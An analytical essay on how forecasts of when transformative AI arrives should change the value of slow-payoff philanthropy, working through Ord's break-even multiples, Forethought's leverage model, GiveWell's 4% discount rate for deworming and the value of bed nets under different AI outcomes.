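Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI. The table might suggest a higher proportion, because under Ord's own forecast the option needs to be only 1.3 to 1.8 times as good as the alternative, and Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next. But Ord also allows for a second advantage of acting early. Few people work on AI safety now and more probably will later, so an extra person adds more today. Ord thinks this matters more in some cases than the risk of finishing too late.

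Slow projects can achieve large multiples. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ord estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as donating alone would have. But an evaluator has to average over the founders who failed. If one founder in 500 achieved a thousandfold gain and the others achieved nothing, the expected multiple would be 2. Giving What We Can has existed for seventeen years, and for a delay that long the break-even multiple is 2.4 on the broad forecast and 1.4 on the late one, so such a venture would be worth starting only on the late forecast.

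All these comparisons assume that the donor wants the highest expected value. Some donors dislike paying for something that will probably make no difference, and would turn down a 5% chance of success even at thirty times the payoff. They can reasonably prefer the fast option, but they should recognise that they prefer it because of their attitude to risk. If they justify the choice by lowering their estimate of the slow project's chances, they will misjudge the next project too.

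### Leverage

Projects aimed at different arrival dates differ in their chance of finishing in time and in how much they can achieve if the date is right. Forethought calls the second of these leverage, meaning the expected impact of a strategy given that AI arrives at a particular time. A planner needs to multiply each date's probability by its leverage.

Longer timelines offer more leverage partly because resources grow. Forethought puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of the work on AI risk, at 10–25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Money is also hard to spend well quickly, since new organisations need staff and new researchers need training. And if AI develops more slowly after a late arrival, donors may have a long period in which they can pay for AI systems that do research at a roughly human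 level and that people can still control.

The arguments for focusing on short timelines are also strong. If transformative AI comes soon, few others will have had time to act, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher, so there is more risk to reduce. People who worry about AI risk also have close ties to today's leading companies, and would lose much of the influence this gives them if a government took over development or China took the lead.

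Critics of Ord's essay add that it is easier to design work for a world that still resembles this one, and that people think more clearly about near and concrete problems. They also expect work aimed at an early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at a late arrival would be if AI comes early. This last claim is contested because AI companies have used the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing the frontier, which does harm if there was time to go slowly. Others reply that the companies would have pushed it anyway.

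Whether to focus on early or late arrival depends on the work. Preventing an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that a takeover would destroy. Improving the future in other ways, such as making it harder for a small group to seize power, is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens. Forethought thinks that chance is higher on longer timelines, so it recommends that people doing the second kind of work focus on arrival more than ten years away. For preventing takeover, it recommends focusing on arrival in two to ten years. Researchers who can start at once should focus on the early end of that range, and funders on the later end.

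Leverage can reverse a ranking based on probability alone. Suppose a donor can fund either a rapid project that reduces takeover risk only if AI arrives by the end of 2031, or a book that reduces it only if AI arrives later. The broad forecast gives a 21% probability of the earlier arrival and 79% of the later one. If each would cut the risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in the relevant period, the book is worth 3.8 times as much. If the rapid project would instead cut the risk by five points, its expected reduction is 1.05 points, compared with 0.79 for the book, so the rapid project ranks higher.

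So far every future has had the same value. Forethought's estimates of the future's value if transformative AI arrives in 2027, 2035 or 2045 came from two researchers. Each multiplied the probabilities that no tiny group takes control, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that they then reason and bargain well. The first researcher's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the printed 0.14, so on that estimate the future is worth about 75% more if AI arrives in 2035 than in 2045, not 90% more. The table assigns each world to the nearest of the three dates and sets the value for 2027 to 1.

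| AI arrives | Probability, broad forecast | Rapid project cuts risk by | Book cuts risk by | Value of the future, first researcher | Value of the future, second researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2031 | 21% | 5 points | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2032 to 2040 | 33% | 0 | 1 point | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| After 2040 | 46% | 0 | 1 point | 0.75 | 0.96 |

With these weights, the book is worth 0.78 on the first researcher's estimates and 0.96 on the second's, while the rapid project stays at 1.05. To match the book, the rapid project must cut the risk by 3.7 times as much on the first researcher's estimates and 4.6 times as much on the second's, compared with 3.8 times when every future has the same value. The weights matter little here because the book gains value in the middle worlds and loses it in the late ones. Forethought's researchers also say that a slightly different model, or another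 attempt on a different day, could have made the early worlds the most valuable.

The result is much more sensitive to whether the rapid project has any use later. If it also cut the risk by half a point in worlds where transformative AI arrives after 2031, it would need to achieve only 1.9 times as much as the book in the early worlds, before any weighting for the value of the future. So if the critics are right that early work transfers well, the rapid project needs only half the advantage it otherwise would. Under the short forecast, the rapid project is better even if the two have equal effects, because transformative AI has a 72% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Under the late forecast, it would need to achieve about twelve times as much as the book.

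### Plans fitted to the present

Ord argues that slow work often has more leverage when AI comes late, but a slow project benefits from the extra time only if it suits the world in which it finishes. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. A burst investment bubble may have ruined today's leading AI companies. Export controls on advanced chips may have pushed China to build a strong chip industry, and China may have invaded Taiwan, where the West gets most of its best chips. Unemployment caused by AI could be above 10%, and voters might support regulation that no politician would propose today.

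As evidence that nine years can bring this much change, Ord cites the previous nine, which included a pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the whole history of large language models. Ord doesn't predict particular events, but the examples support the weaker claim that some upheaval of this size is likely. That is enough to make it risky to plan around present conditions.

A plan designed for present political conditions can therefore lose its value either because AI arrives or because those conditions end. Suppose the conditions have a 15% chance of ending in any given year, whether or not AI arrives. They would then have a 44% chance of lasting five years, and a book that depends on them would keep only 35% of its value on the broad forecast, instead of 79%. After ten years it would keep 11%, and its break-even multiple would be 9 instead of 1.8. In this example, political change reduces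 the plan's value more than AI does. A topical book would be a better choice than a more general one only if it would do more than twice as much good while conditions last.

Political change can also open up options, so Ord recommends taking seriously some approaches that would fail today. An international treaty on AI that has little chance now might pass after a decade of job losses. Ord also warns people who work on AI risk against compromising their values to please current political and business leaders, and against public statements that will look foolish if transformative AI takes longer. Such statements could reduce their influence in the scenarios where they have the most time to use it. For example, a book that confidently predicts transformative AI by 2028 might sell well next year but damage its author's credibility if AI takes until 2040.

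## Deworming: child health that pays off in adult earnings

Ord's book would do all its good around 2031, whereas deworming does a little good every year for forty years, starting when the treated child is old enough to work. Children pick up parasitic worms from contaminated soil and water. The pills that kill the worms are cheap and have few side effects, so programmes treat every child in a school without testing for infection. Evidence Action, the charity that runs Deworm the World, gives an average cost of under 50 US cents per treatment in *A Change in Designation, Not Evaluation*. Worms seldom kill, and few children have severe symptoms, so nearly all the value GiveWell attributes to the pills comes from higher adult earnings.

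### One trial in Kenya

The case for higher earnings rests mainly on a single experiment. From 1998 a charity gave deworming pills to pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, in western Kenya, and the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied the results. The schools joined in three groups over several years, so pupils in the early groups had two to three more years of treatment than pupils in the last. The charity treated whole schools because worms spread through the soil, so a child who takes the pills also protects classmates, and comparing treated and untreated pupils within one school would miss that benefit. Miguel and Kremer reported in 2004 that treatment cut absence from school by a quarter but did not improve test scores.

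Researchers interviewed the same people about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. At 20 years, those who had received the extra years of pills spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour than the others. GiveWell averages earnings and consumption over all three rounds and gets a rise of 0.109 in the natural logarithm of income, or about 11.5%.

GiveWell thinks that figure is far too high. Alex Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, explained why in a reply to McGuire, Dupret and Plant, who replicated the deworming analysis for the Happier Lives Institute in 2022. GiveWell starts from a sceptical belief about how much childhood pills could raise adult income, then combines it with the trial result, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. In Cohen's illustration, the starting belief is an effect of 0.5, give or take 0.25, and the trial measures 10, give or take 1. The belief's margin of error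 is a quarter of the trial's, so it gets 16 times the weight and the combined estimate is 1.1. For the Kenyan data, GiveWell cuts the measured effect by 87%, which leaves an income gain of about 1.4%. Added up over forty years and discounted, that gain is worth about as much to each child as a single year of 12% higher income, which still makes deworming a good buy at less than 50 cents a treatment.

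There are several reasons for scepticism. Nobody has replicated the long-run result. All three groups eventually got pills, so the trial compared more treatment with less. Nobody knows how the pills would raise earnings without raising test scores, and McGuire and colleagues point out that the pooled gains are not statistically significant. In 2015 epidemiologists who reanalysed the original data challenged the attendance findings, and the dispute became known as the worm wars. GiveWell later removed the deworming charities from its list of top charities, saying the effects were too uncertain, as Devex reported in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*. It still rated the programmes highly cost-effective because of a small chance of large income gains.

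Doubts about the size of the gain don't change the share of it that depends on AI's timing, because an 87% cut reduces the gains in 2035 and 2065 by the same proportion, but doubts about when the gain arrives can. McGuire and colleagues found that the gain shrank by about 12% a year between rounds of interviews, and calculated that a continued decline would reduce the total benefit by 60%. Cohen replied that a declining series should start above its average, which makes up for much of the later loss, and that the three rounds might be noisy measurements of one constant effect. McGuire and colleagues accepted the point about the starting value. GiveWell eventually settled on a 10% reduction, giving 50% weight to the view that the decline is real.

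### The 4% rate

GiveWell models the earnings gain as starting eight years after treatment and lasting forty years, which is 2034 to 2073 for a child treated at the end of 2026. In an internal note, GiveWell (2020) explained why it discounts these gains at 4% a year. Of the 4 points, 1.7 are for rising incomes and 0.9 are for benefits outside the model, such as less stress and better nutrition, that compound over time and so are worth more if they come early. The other 1.4 are for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that an event or long-term change prevents the benefits. The note's examples are a catastrophe, political instability and a major change in economic structure, so transformative AI clearly belongs in this category.

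The 1.4 points came from the judgement of one researcher, James Snowden. In 2018 GiveWell had used about 0.5, which it described as an intuitive feeling. Caitlin McGugan, who gave an independent view in 2020, preferred a total rate of 6% but thought 4% was reasonable.

GiveWell was still using a 4% discount rate when Rethink Priorities reviewed the rate in 2023. GiveWell (2026) doesn't state a rate on its current cost-effectiveness page. In a blog post on its moral weights, GiveWell says it discounts future benefits for "intertemporal uncertainty", including fundamental changes that would make a programme ineffective. The calculations below therefore start from 4%.

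### Two critiques and the reviews

The 2022 critique of GiveWell's timelines recalculated the 1.4 points from AI forecasts by converting median dates into constant yearly hazards. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median, then 2040, gave 3.8%, and the 2059 median from a survey of 738 AI experts gave 1.9%. Either figure, for AI alone, is higher than GiveWell's allowance for everything that might go wrong. Adding about half a point for other upheavals brought the total discount rate to 7% or 5%, which cut the value of deworming by 45–46% or 19%.

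The profile alone reproduces both cuts. If r is 1 ÷ (1 + the discount rate), one unit of benefit a year from year 8 to year 47 is worth

r⁸ × (1 − r⁴⁰) ÷ (1 − r)

which comes to 15.0 units at 4%, 12.2 at 5% and 8.3 at 7%. That is a fall of 19% at 5% and 45% at 7%. Joshi (2022), in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, changed the rate in GiveWell's full spreadsheet instead. Moving from 4% to 5% cut the four deworming charities by 17–18%. The two methods agree so closely because nearly all the charities' value comes from later earnings.

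The other 2022 critique accepted 4% as a best guess but objected to using only one rate. Suppose 2% and 6% are equally likely. The programme is worth 23.8 units at 2% and 10.0 at 6%, an average of 16.9, which is 12% higher than its value at 4%. If every whole-number rate from 0% to 8% is equally likely, the average is 22% higher. Using only the best guess therefore undervalues the programme, for the reason Weitzman gave.

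Later reviewers paid more attention to rising incomes than to AI. Kudymowa and Hu's *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which GiveWell commissioned from Rethink Priorities, recommended raising the total rate to 4.3%. GiveWell measures deworming's benefit as a percentage of income, and a given percentage gain is worth more pounds as the recipient gets richer, so the growth part of the rate is (η − 1) × g instead of the Ramsey formula's η × g. GiveWell assumes 3% growth and an η of 1.59, which gives about 1.8% after correcting a small spreadsheet error. The reviewers' growth estimate of 3.3% raises this to 2.0%.

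Kudymowa and Hu also found that GiveWell uses two different values of η. GiveWell counts every doubling of income as equally valuable, which implies an η of 1, but uses 1.59 to set the discount rate. Using an η of 1 throughout removes the growth part of the discount rate and lowers the total to 2.3%, so the choice of η matters far more than the difference between 4% and 4.3%.

The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, asked three evaluators to assess the review. Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluators agreed on setting pure time preference to zero but disagreed about η and about discounting health. One criticism was that discounting percentage gains at 4% amounts to discounting pounds at over 7%, so GiveWell's rate isn't comparable with that of a funder who counts in pounds. Another evaluator, in The Unjournal's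 *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), thought 4.0% and 4.3% were both reasonable, and that choosing between them was pointless because the right rate probably varies between regions by more than the gap between them.

| Rate | Where it comes from | Value of the profile | Change from 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Kudymowa and Hu, if η is 1 throughout | 22.1 | +47% |
| 4% | GiveWell | 15.0 | |
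| 4.3% | Kudymowa and Hu, recommended | 14.1 | −6% |
| 4.8% | Joshi, tentative recommendation | 12.7 | −16% |
| 5% | 2022 critique, AI median of 2059 | 12.2 | −19% |
| 6% | McGugan | 10.0 | −33% |
| 7% | 2022 critique, AI median of 2040 | 8.3 | −45% |
| 10% | Lower end of the World Bank's range | 5.0 | −67% |

Neither Joshi nor Kudymowa and Hu tested the 1.4 points against a forecast of transformative AI. Kudymowa and Hu tentatively kept the figure because organisations linked to effective altruism put existential risk at between 0.1% and 2.3% a year. Joshi estimated the risk from all catastrophes at 2.3% a year. AI accounted for 0.1 points of that, based on a 10% chance that it causes extinction this century. But the earnings gain could also end if everyone survives and most paid work disappears. Estimates of extinction risk exclude that outcome, although GiveWell's definition of temporal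 uncertainty includes it.

### The calculation year by year

A yearly hazard of 1.4% implies a 72% chance that nothing upsets the programme by 2050 and a median upheaval around 2076. Even the late forecast, for AI alone, gives only a 60% chance of reaching 2050. Taking out the 1.4 points, so as not to count AI twice, leaves a discount rate of 2.6%:

Expected value = sum, for t from 8 to 47, of S(t) ÷ 1.026ᵗ

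In 2034, the first year of higher earnings, discounting reduces one unit to 0.81. Under the broad forecast, there is a 65% chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, so the year contributes 0.81 × 0.65, or 0.53. By 2050, discounting reduces the unit to 0.54 and the chance falls to 34%, so that year contributes 0.18. The year 2073 contributes 0.06.

| Years | Value if AI changed nothing | Expected value, broad forecast | Part retained |
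|---|---|---|---|
| 2034–2043 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 51% |
| 2044–2050 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 37% |
| 2051–2060 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 30% |
| 2061–2073 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 23% |
| All years | 20.6 | 7.7 | 37% |

On this forecast, transformative AI has a 34% chance of arriving late, in which case deworming delivers the 11.4 units due by 2050. That contributes 3.8 expected units. Adding the 2.4 expected units due after 2050 gives 6.3 of the 7.7 total, a late-world share of 82%. The late-year share, which counts only the units due after 2050, is 32%.

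| Forecast | Retained value | Late-world share | Late-year share | Constant discount rate with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9% | 67% | 30% | 17% |
| Constant hazard, median 2038 | 30% | 67% | 21% | 8.7% |
| Broad, median 2038 | 37% | 82% | 32% | 7.4% |
| Late | 62% | 86% | 33% | 4.7% |

The constant hazard, which applies the 2022 critique's method to Ord's median, undervalues the programme by a fifth. About three quarters of the shortfall is in benefits due after 2050. The short forecast's late-world share depends on a 6% tail, as it did for the fifty-year programme. Late-world shares are high even for the short forecast because the programme produces no benefits for its first eight years, so worlds where AI arrives before 2034 contribute nothing.

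These percentages are relative to deworming's value at a 2.6% discount rate, which is 20.6 units. GiveWell's published estimates already include the other 1.4 points, which lower that value to 15.0 units. If all 1.4 points were for AI, deworming keeps 51% of GiveWell's estimate under the broad forecast. But some were presumably for wars and political collapse, and those risks should stay in the rate. If all 1.4 points were for those risks, the evaluator should keep discounting at 4% and also apply the survival curve, which leaves 5.9 units, or 39% of GiveWell's estimate. The right figure under the broad forecast therefore lies between 39% and 51%.

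If the gains fade by 12% a year, a larger share of the benefit comes in the 2030s, and the programme retains 50% of its value on the broad forecast instead of 37%. The late-year share drops from 32% to 4%. Fading makes the programme worth less in total but less dependent on AI coming late, so an evaluator shouldn't apply the full discounts for both fading and AI.

### When AI reaches poor countries late

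In the estimates so far, the gains stop everywhere on the day AI reaches the forecast milestone, but AI may take longer to affect a trader in Busia. Readers of the 2022 critique disagreed about how much longer. Coefficient Giving's central guess, in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), is that AI-driven growth will reach poor economies ten years after it reaches the richest ones.

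The argument is about costs. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to run saves money when it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, and loses $48,000 when it replaces one paid $2,000 in Lilongwe. Poor countries also pay higher interest, have less reliable electricity and depend more on farming and mining, where AI is less capable than at office work. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, turns these costs into a formula:

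Lag = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(how many times worse the country's ratio of machine cost to labour cost is)

If machine costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the lag is about ten years, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings. Past technologies provide a rough check. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years after. The smartphone, which is cheap and needs little else to be useful, still took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa. Latham-Proença tests lags from 5 to 20 years.

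If the earnings gains continue until AI reaches the country, the survival curve shifts by the length of the lag.

| Forecast | Retained value, no lag | Retained value, ten-year lag | Late-world share, ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| Broad | 37% | 58% | 71% |
| Late | 62% | 77% | 91% |

The lag helps most on the short forecast because it guarantees the first three years of earnings in every world, which also lowers the late-world share from 67% to 39%. On the broad forecast, retained value is 46% with a five-year lag and 76% with a twenty-year lag. The length of the lag therefore matters about as much as the choice between the broad and late forecasts, but there is less research on it.

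A lag in the spread of robots wouldn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. If one in ten arrivals of transformative AI is a catastrophe that ends the gains everywhere at once, a ten-year lag in the other nine gives 56% on the broad forecast instead of 58%. A more serious concern is that the people who gain most from deworming may work in the jobs that AI reaches first. Twenty years after the trial, the treated group was more likely to live in cities and worked more hours outside farming. Fan and Nguyen (2026), using data on how people use Anthropic's models, find that a small group of professionals generates virtually all the value from AI use in developing economies. That suggests most urban workers in Kenya are not yet exposed, but it is weak evidence about the 2040s.

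### When incomes grow fast

The gains in earnings could continue even after AI reaches the country. They come from treatment in childhood, so a later cure for worms wouldn't remove them. An AI boom would make an extra pound worth much less, but GiveWell treats the gain as a percentage increase in earnings, which would hold its value better than a fixed sum.

How much better depends on η. If η is 1, a 1.4% rise in income does the same good for a rich person as for a poor one, so growth alone doesn't reduce the benefit. GiveWell (2025) assumes this in its moral weights, which value doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. If η is 1.59, the same percentage gain does about a quarter as much good for someone who has become ten times richer.

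Suppose the gains persist in full and incomes in poor countries start growing at 18% a year instead of 3% as soon as AI arrives. This is an extreme case, because Coefficient Giving uses 18% for a fully automated economy and reaches it only after a 15-year transition. With an η of 1.59, the programme still retains 60% of its value on the broad forecast, 37% from before AI arrives and 23% from afterwards. Slower growth would leave more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid-progress scenario, AI experts expect growth of roughly 5% in 2050. At that rate, the value of a percentage gain would fall only about 1% a year faster than GiveWell already assumes.

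Most of the loss comes from assuming that a healthier childhood stops raising a person's income. That could happen if wages become a small part of what people live on. When half of someone's income comes from transfers or cheap imports, a 1.4% rise in earnings is only a 0.7% rise in income. It could also happen if AI tutors and doctors let the untreated children catch up. But the advantage could persist, since healthier people might do better in whatever work remains. Deworming studies can't show which will happen, because the Kenyan adults have only worked in an economy without transformative AI.

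### Would it still be worth funding?

GiveWell is already leaving deworming, for reasons unrelated to AI. When it approved a $1.4 million grant to Deworm the World, GiveWell (2025) explained that deworming was no longer a priority because it takes a lot of staff time for little spending and its estimated value is uncertain. In Kenya, the share of people with soil-transmitted worms had fallen from 32.3% to 5.8%. If the benefit of a treatment is proportional to the infection rate, that fall has reduced the benefit by 82%, more than AI does under the broad or late forecast. GiveWell's main worry about leaving is that infections will rebound if treatment stops.

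The programme GiveWell still wants to fund is in Nigeria. GiveWell previously estimated that deworming there, outside Lagos, does 11–15 times as much good as giving people cash, and its bar for funding is now 6 times. If that estimate used the 4% rate, replacing the 1.4 points with a survival curve changes the multiple to 9.4–12.8 on the late forecast, 5.6–7.7 on the broad one and 1.4–1.9 on the short one. A ten-year lag raises the broad figure to 8.7–11.9, which is above the bar, and the short figure to 3.9–5.4, which is still below it. A full comparison would also apply the forecasts to the other programmes competing for the money, since the bar would fall if they lost value too.

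## Bed nets: a benefit that may outlast the arrival of AI

Deworming loses most of its value on the broad forecast because its gains build up over decades of a treated child's working life. A bed net's benefit comes almost at once. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly children under five in sub-Saharan Africa. An insecticide-treated net keeps mosquitoes off a sleeping child and kills some of them. If it prevents a death in 2028, AI can't undo that in 2035, although it may change how long and how well the child lives afterwards.

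### An early rescue and a long life

According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a net costs about $6, and grants to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It expects the grant to prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100 or so.

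Most countries with a lot of malaria hand out nets every three years, but many nets wear out sooner. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates about two years of effective protection per net. For the DRC grant, described in GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, researchers used household surveys to track the share of infants who slept under a net. It was over 80% just after a campaign, around 50% after two years and about 20% after three. If protection falls in proportion to use, prevented deaths come on average about 15 months after a campaign, and nearly four fifths come within two years.

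The evidence that nets prevent deaths is much stronger than the evidence that deworming raises earnings. Randomised trials found that handing out nets cut malaria cases by 45%. In the DRC, children born in the year after a net campaign had 16% lower mortality than those born just before, although the margin of error in GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* narrowly includes no effect.

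GiveWell attributes most of a net's value to preventing deaths and the rest to higher income in later life. In its 2023 model for Uganda, deaths prevented among under-fives made up 59% of the benefits, deaths prevented among older people 9%, and higher income 32%. For a newer net grant, GiveWell put these shares at 63%, 17% and 21%. It bases the income estimate on two studies of past malaria eradication campaigns, and cuts their combined estimate by 70%. The income gains depend on AI's timing in much the same way as deworming's gains.

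The rest is the value of preventing a death. Some of that value is immediate, such as sparing the family grief, but most people would say the larger part is the life the child goes on to have. GiveWell doesn't separate the two. It assigns a weight of 127 to preventing the death of a child aged one to four, against 1 for a year of doubled consumption. The weight is 84 for a newborn and 86 for a forty-year-old, so the weights aren't proportional to the years of life left. The calculation below counts only life-years, which makes a net look more exposed to AI than it would if some of the value were treated as immediate.

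### Three outcomes for a saved child

Suppose a net saves a child at the end of 2026 who then has sixty more years to live, and count each year as one unit of value. If AI arrives T years later, the child has already gained T units, and the value after arrival, A(T), depends on how AI affects the rest of the child's life.

If AI kills everyone, A(T) is zero and V(T) is simply T. If life goes on as it does now, A(T) is 60 − T, so V(T) is 60 whatever the date. AI could also make life longer or better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers a modest case, in which people gain twenty years, and a radical one, in which medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which implies roughly 1,400 more years of life. The paper also considers a life that is twice as good. The table gives each outcome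 as if it were certain to follow AI's arrival.

| After AI arrives | V(T), arrival in 2036 | V(T), arrival in 2066 | Late-world share, short forecast | Broad | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10 | 40 | 57% | 75% | 86% |
| Life as now | 60 | 60 | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Twenty extra years | 80 | 80 | 5% | 31% | 57% |
| Same length, twice as good | 110 | 80 | 3% | 25% | 50% |
| 1,400 more years | 1,410 | 1,440 | 0.3% | 22% | 46% |

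If life goes on as now, the late-world share equals the probability that AI arrives after 2050. A general rule explains why:

Odds of the late-world share = odds of a late world × (average value in late worlds ÷ average value in early worlds)

On the broad forecast, the probability of a late world is 34%, or odds of about 0.51. If arrival means extinction, a saved child lives 49 more years on average in late worlds and 8 in early ones, a ratio of 5.9. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 3 to 1, so late worlds account for 75% of the expected benefit. This share falls towards 34% as the value of life after arrival gets closer to normal, and equals 34% if life goes on as now.

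If AI's arrival makes life better than normal, the share of the bed net's value that comes from late arrival falls below the probability of late arrival. Suppose arrival adds twenty years to the child's life. Early and late arrivals are then both worth 80 units, but the broad forecast gives a 16% chance that AI doesn't arrive within the child's sixty years. Those cases count as late, and the child doesn't get the extra years. If life after arrival is instead twice as good, the date of arrival also matters, because an earlier arrival gives the child more years of the better life.

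A cause can have a low late-world share even if most of its benefits come late. If life goes on as now, a saved child lives sixty more years, 36 of them after 2050, so the late-year share is 60%, well above the late-world share on the broad forecast. For deworming, the late-year share was the lower of the two. The net's later benefits don't depend on AI arriving late, so a funder who becomes convinced that AI will arrive in 2030 has no reason, from that alone, to value those years less.

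### Extinction as a discount

The next table mixes the outcomes, again on the broad forecast.

| Chance of extinction on arrival | Chance of life as now | Chance of a longer life | Expected life-years | Late-world share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 60 | 34% |
| 10% | 90% | 0% | 56 | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 41 | 45% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 22 | 75% |
| 10% | 45% | 45% (twenty extra years) | 64 | 34% |
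| 10% | 80% | 10% (1,400 years) | 169 | 26% |
| 90% | 0% | 10% (1,400 years) | 139 | 29% |

A 10% chance of extinction removes only 6% of the life-years, because the child lives for some years before AI arrives and AI may arrive too late to matter. The loss is 9% on the short forecast and 4% on the late one. A catastrophe that killed only some people would reduce the value in proportion to the share killed. Only AI outcomes that kill the child or make life much worse reduce the value of the saved years. A cure for malaria in 2040 wouldn't, and neither would an upheaval that made the child's schooling or job obsolete, though the upheaval could wipe out the later income gains.

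The distinction affects how an evaluator should discount. In its 2020 note, GiveWell said it doesn't discount mortality benefits, but Kudymowa and Hu say it discounts health benefits by the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty. If that rate covers only the 15 months before the average death is prevented, it cuts the value by less than 2%. Applied to each of the child's sixty years, it would cut the value by a third, to 40 life-years. For AI to cause the same cut on the broad forecast, its arrival would have to be slightly more likely than not to kill everyone. Most of what GiveWell lists under temporal uncertainty rarely ends a life, so the full 1.4% shouldn't be applied to life-years.

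The programme's total value also includes its income benefits. Suppose that these make up 21% of the total and keep the same share of GiveWell's estimate as deworming did, 39–51% on the broad forecast. With a 10% chance of extinction, the net programme then keeps 82–85% of its value. To match a net grant after adjusting for AI, a deworming grant would therefore have to look 1.7 to 2.1 times as good before the adjustment. On the short forecast, nets keep about three quarters of their value and deworming keeps roughly an eighth at most.

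### Should a possible longer life count?

Including the possibility of longer lives can reverse these results. Under the broad forecast, a 10% chance of extinction reduces the saved child's expected life-years by 3.8. A 23% chance of twenty extra years would offset this loss, as would about a 1 in 300 chance of 1,400 extra years. In the last row of the table, extinction is nine times as likely as a very long life, yet saving the child is still worth more than twice as much as it would be without AI.

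One reason to count this benefit is consistency, since an evaluator who values a saved life less because AI might end it should also value it more because AI might extend it. Young children are also the people most likely to benefit. A child saved now would be in their twenties in 2050, and the broad forecast gives an 84% chance that AI arrives within the sixty years.

One objection is that the treatments wouldn't reach the children whom nets protect. A commenter on *The costs of caution* points out that cures already exist for many of the worst diseases and that people still die because they can't pay for them. Malaria is an example, since a $6 net can prevent it. But a toddler could live long enough to benefit from treatments that arrive late. Even if life extension reached the DRC forty years after the milestone, the broad forecast gives a 62% chance that it would come within the child's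 sixty years. The objection is stronger if the treatments never arrive, and it can justify a much lower probability of a longer life, but not easily one below 1 in 300.

The size of the gain is easier to challenge. As Bostrom notes, it is far smaller if distant years count for less. With a constant yearly risk of death, the value of a life is 1 ÷ (yearly risk + discount rate). At a 3% discount rate, Bostrom's 40-year average remaining life becomes 18 discounted years and the 1,400-year one becomes 33, so a life 35 times as long is worth only 1.8 times as much. This is discounting for pure time preference, which GiveWell and many philosophers reject. An evaluator who rejects it can still think that the thousandth year adds less than the fortieth. If the value of a life rises with the logarithm of its length, another 1,400 years is worth about 1.9 times as much to a two-year-old as another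 sixty.

The result also depends on what makes a young child's death bad. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2025) sets out two accounts. On the deprivationist account, the loss is all the wellbeing the rest of the life would have contained, so extra centuries count in full. On the time-relative interest account, the loss also depends on how strongly the child is connected, through memories, plans and character, to the person who would have lived those years. A toddler is only weakly connected to the 60-year-old they would become, and presumably hardly at all to themselves at 900. GiveWell's lower weights for the youngest children are closer to this account.

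Bostrom's calculations take a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. Someone who cares about total wellbeing might reply that a society with advanced AI could create as many happy people as it wanted, so one more survivor would add little. If resources were fixed, the survivor might even take a share from others. But that argument also implies that letting a thousand infants die would be nearly harmless if their parents had a thousand more, which few people accept. A donor unsure between the two views could reasonably count some of the longer life's value, but not all of it.

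Counting the chance of much longer lives does little to settle the choice between nets and work on AI safety. If survivors of the transition live for centuries, preventing extinction protects those centuries for everyone alive, so the value of both rises together. The chance of longer lives matters far more when nets are compared with a programme that raises incomes. For that comparison, it is probably safest to assume that a saved life will be like lives today, with an allowance for extinction and a modest allowance for longer life. Under the broad forecast, a saved life then has about its ordinary value.

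### Would AI have saved the child anyway?

If AI ended malaria everywhere on the day it arrived, nets would add nothing after that day, because the children they protect would have survived without them. For nets handed out at the end of 2026, the chance that the average death is prevented before AI arrives is 98% on the broad and late forecasts. On the short forecast it is 49%, so about half the value would disappear.

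Malaria is unlikely to end as soon as transformative AI arrives, because health workers would still have to deliver any new drug or vaccine. If delivery took just three years, nets handed out now would lose almost none of their value under any forecast of when AI arrives, because nearly all of them would have worn out by then.

The concern is greater for later spending. GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032 (*Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*). For nets handed out at the end of 2032, the chance of preventing the average death before AI ends malaria is 68% on the broad forecast if AI's solution is delivered instantly, and 83% if delivery takes three years. On the short forecast, the figures are 20% and 32%. A ten-year delivery time would remove the concern.

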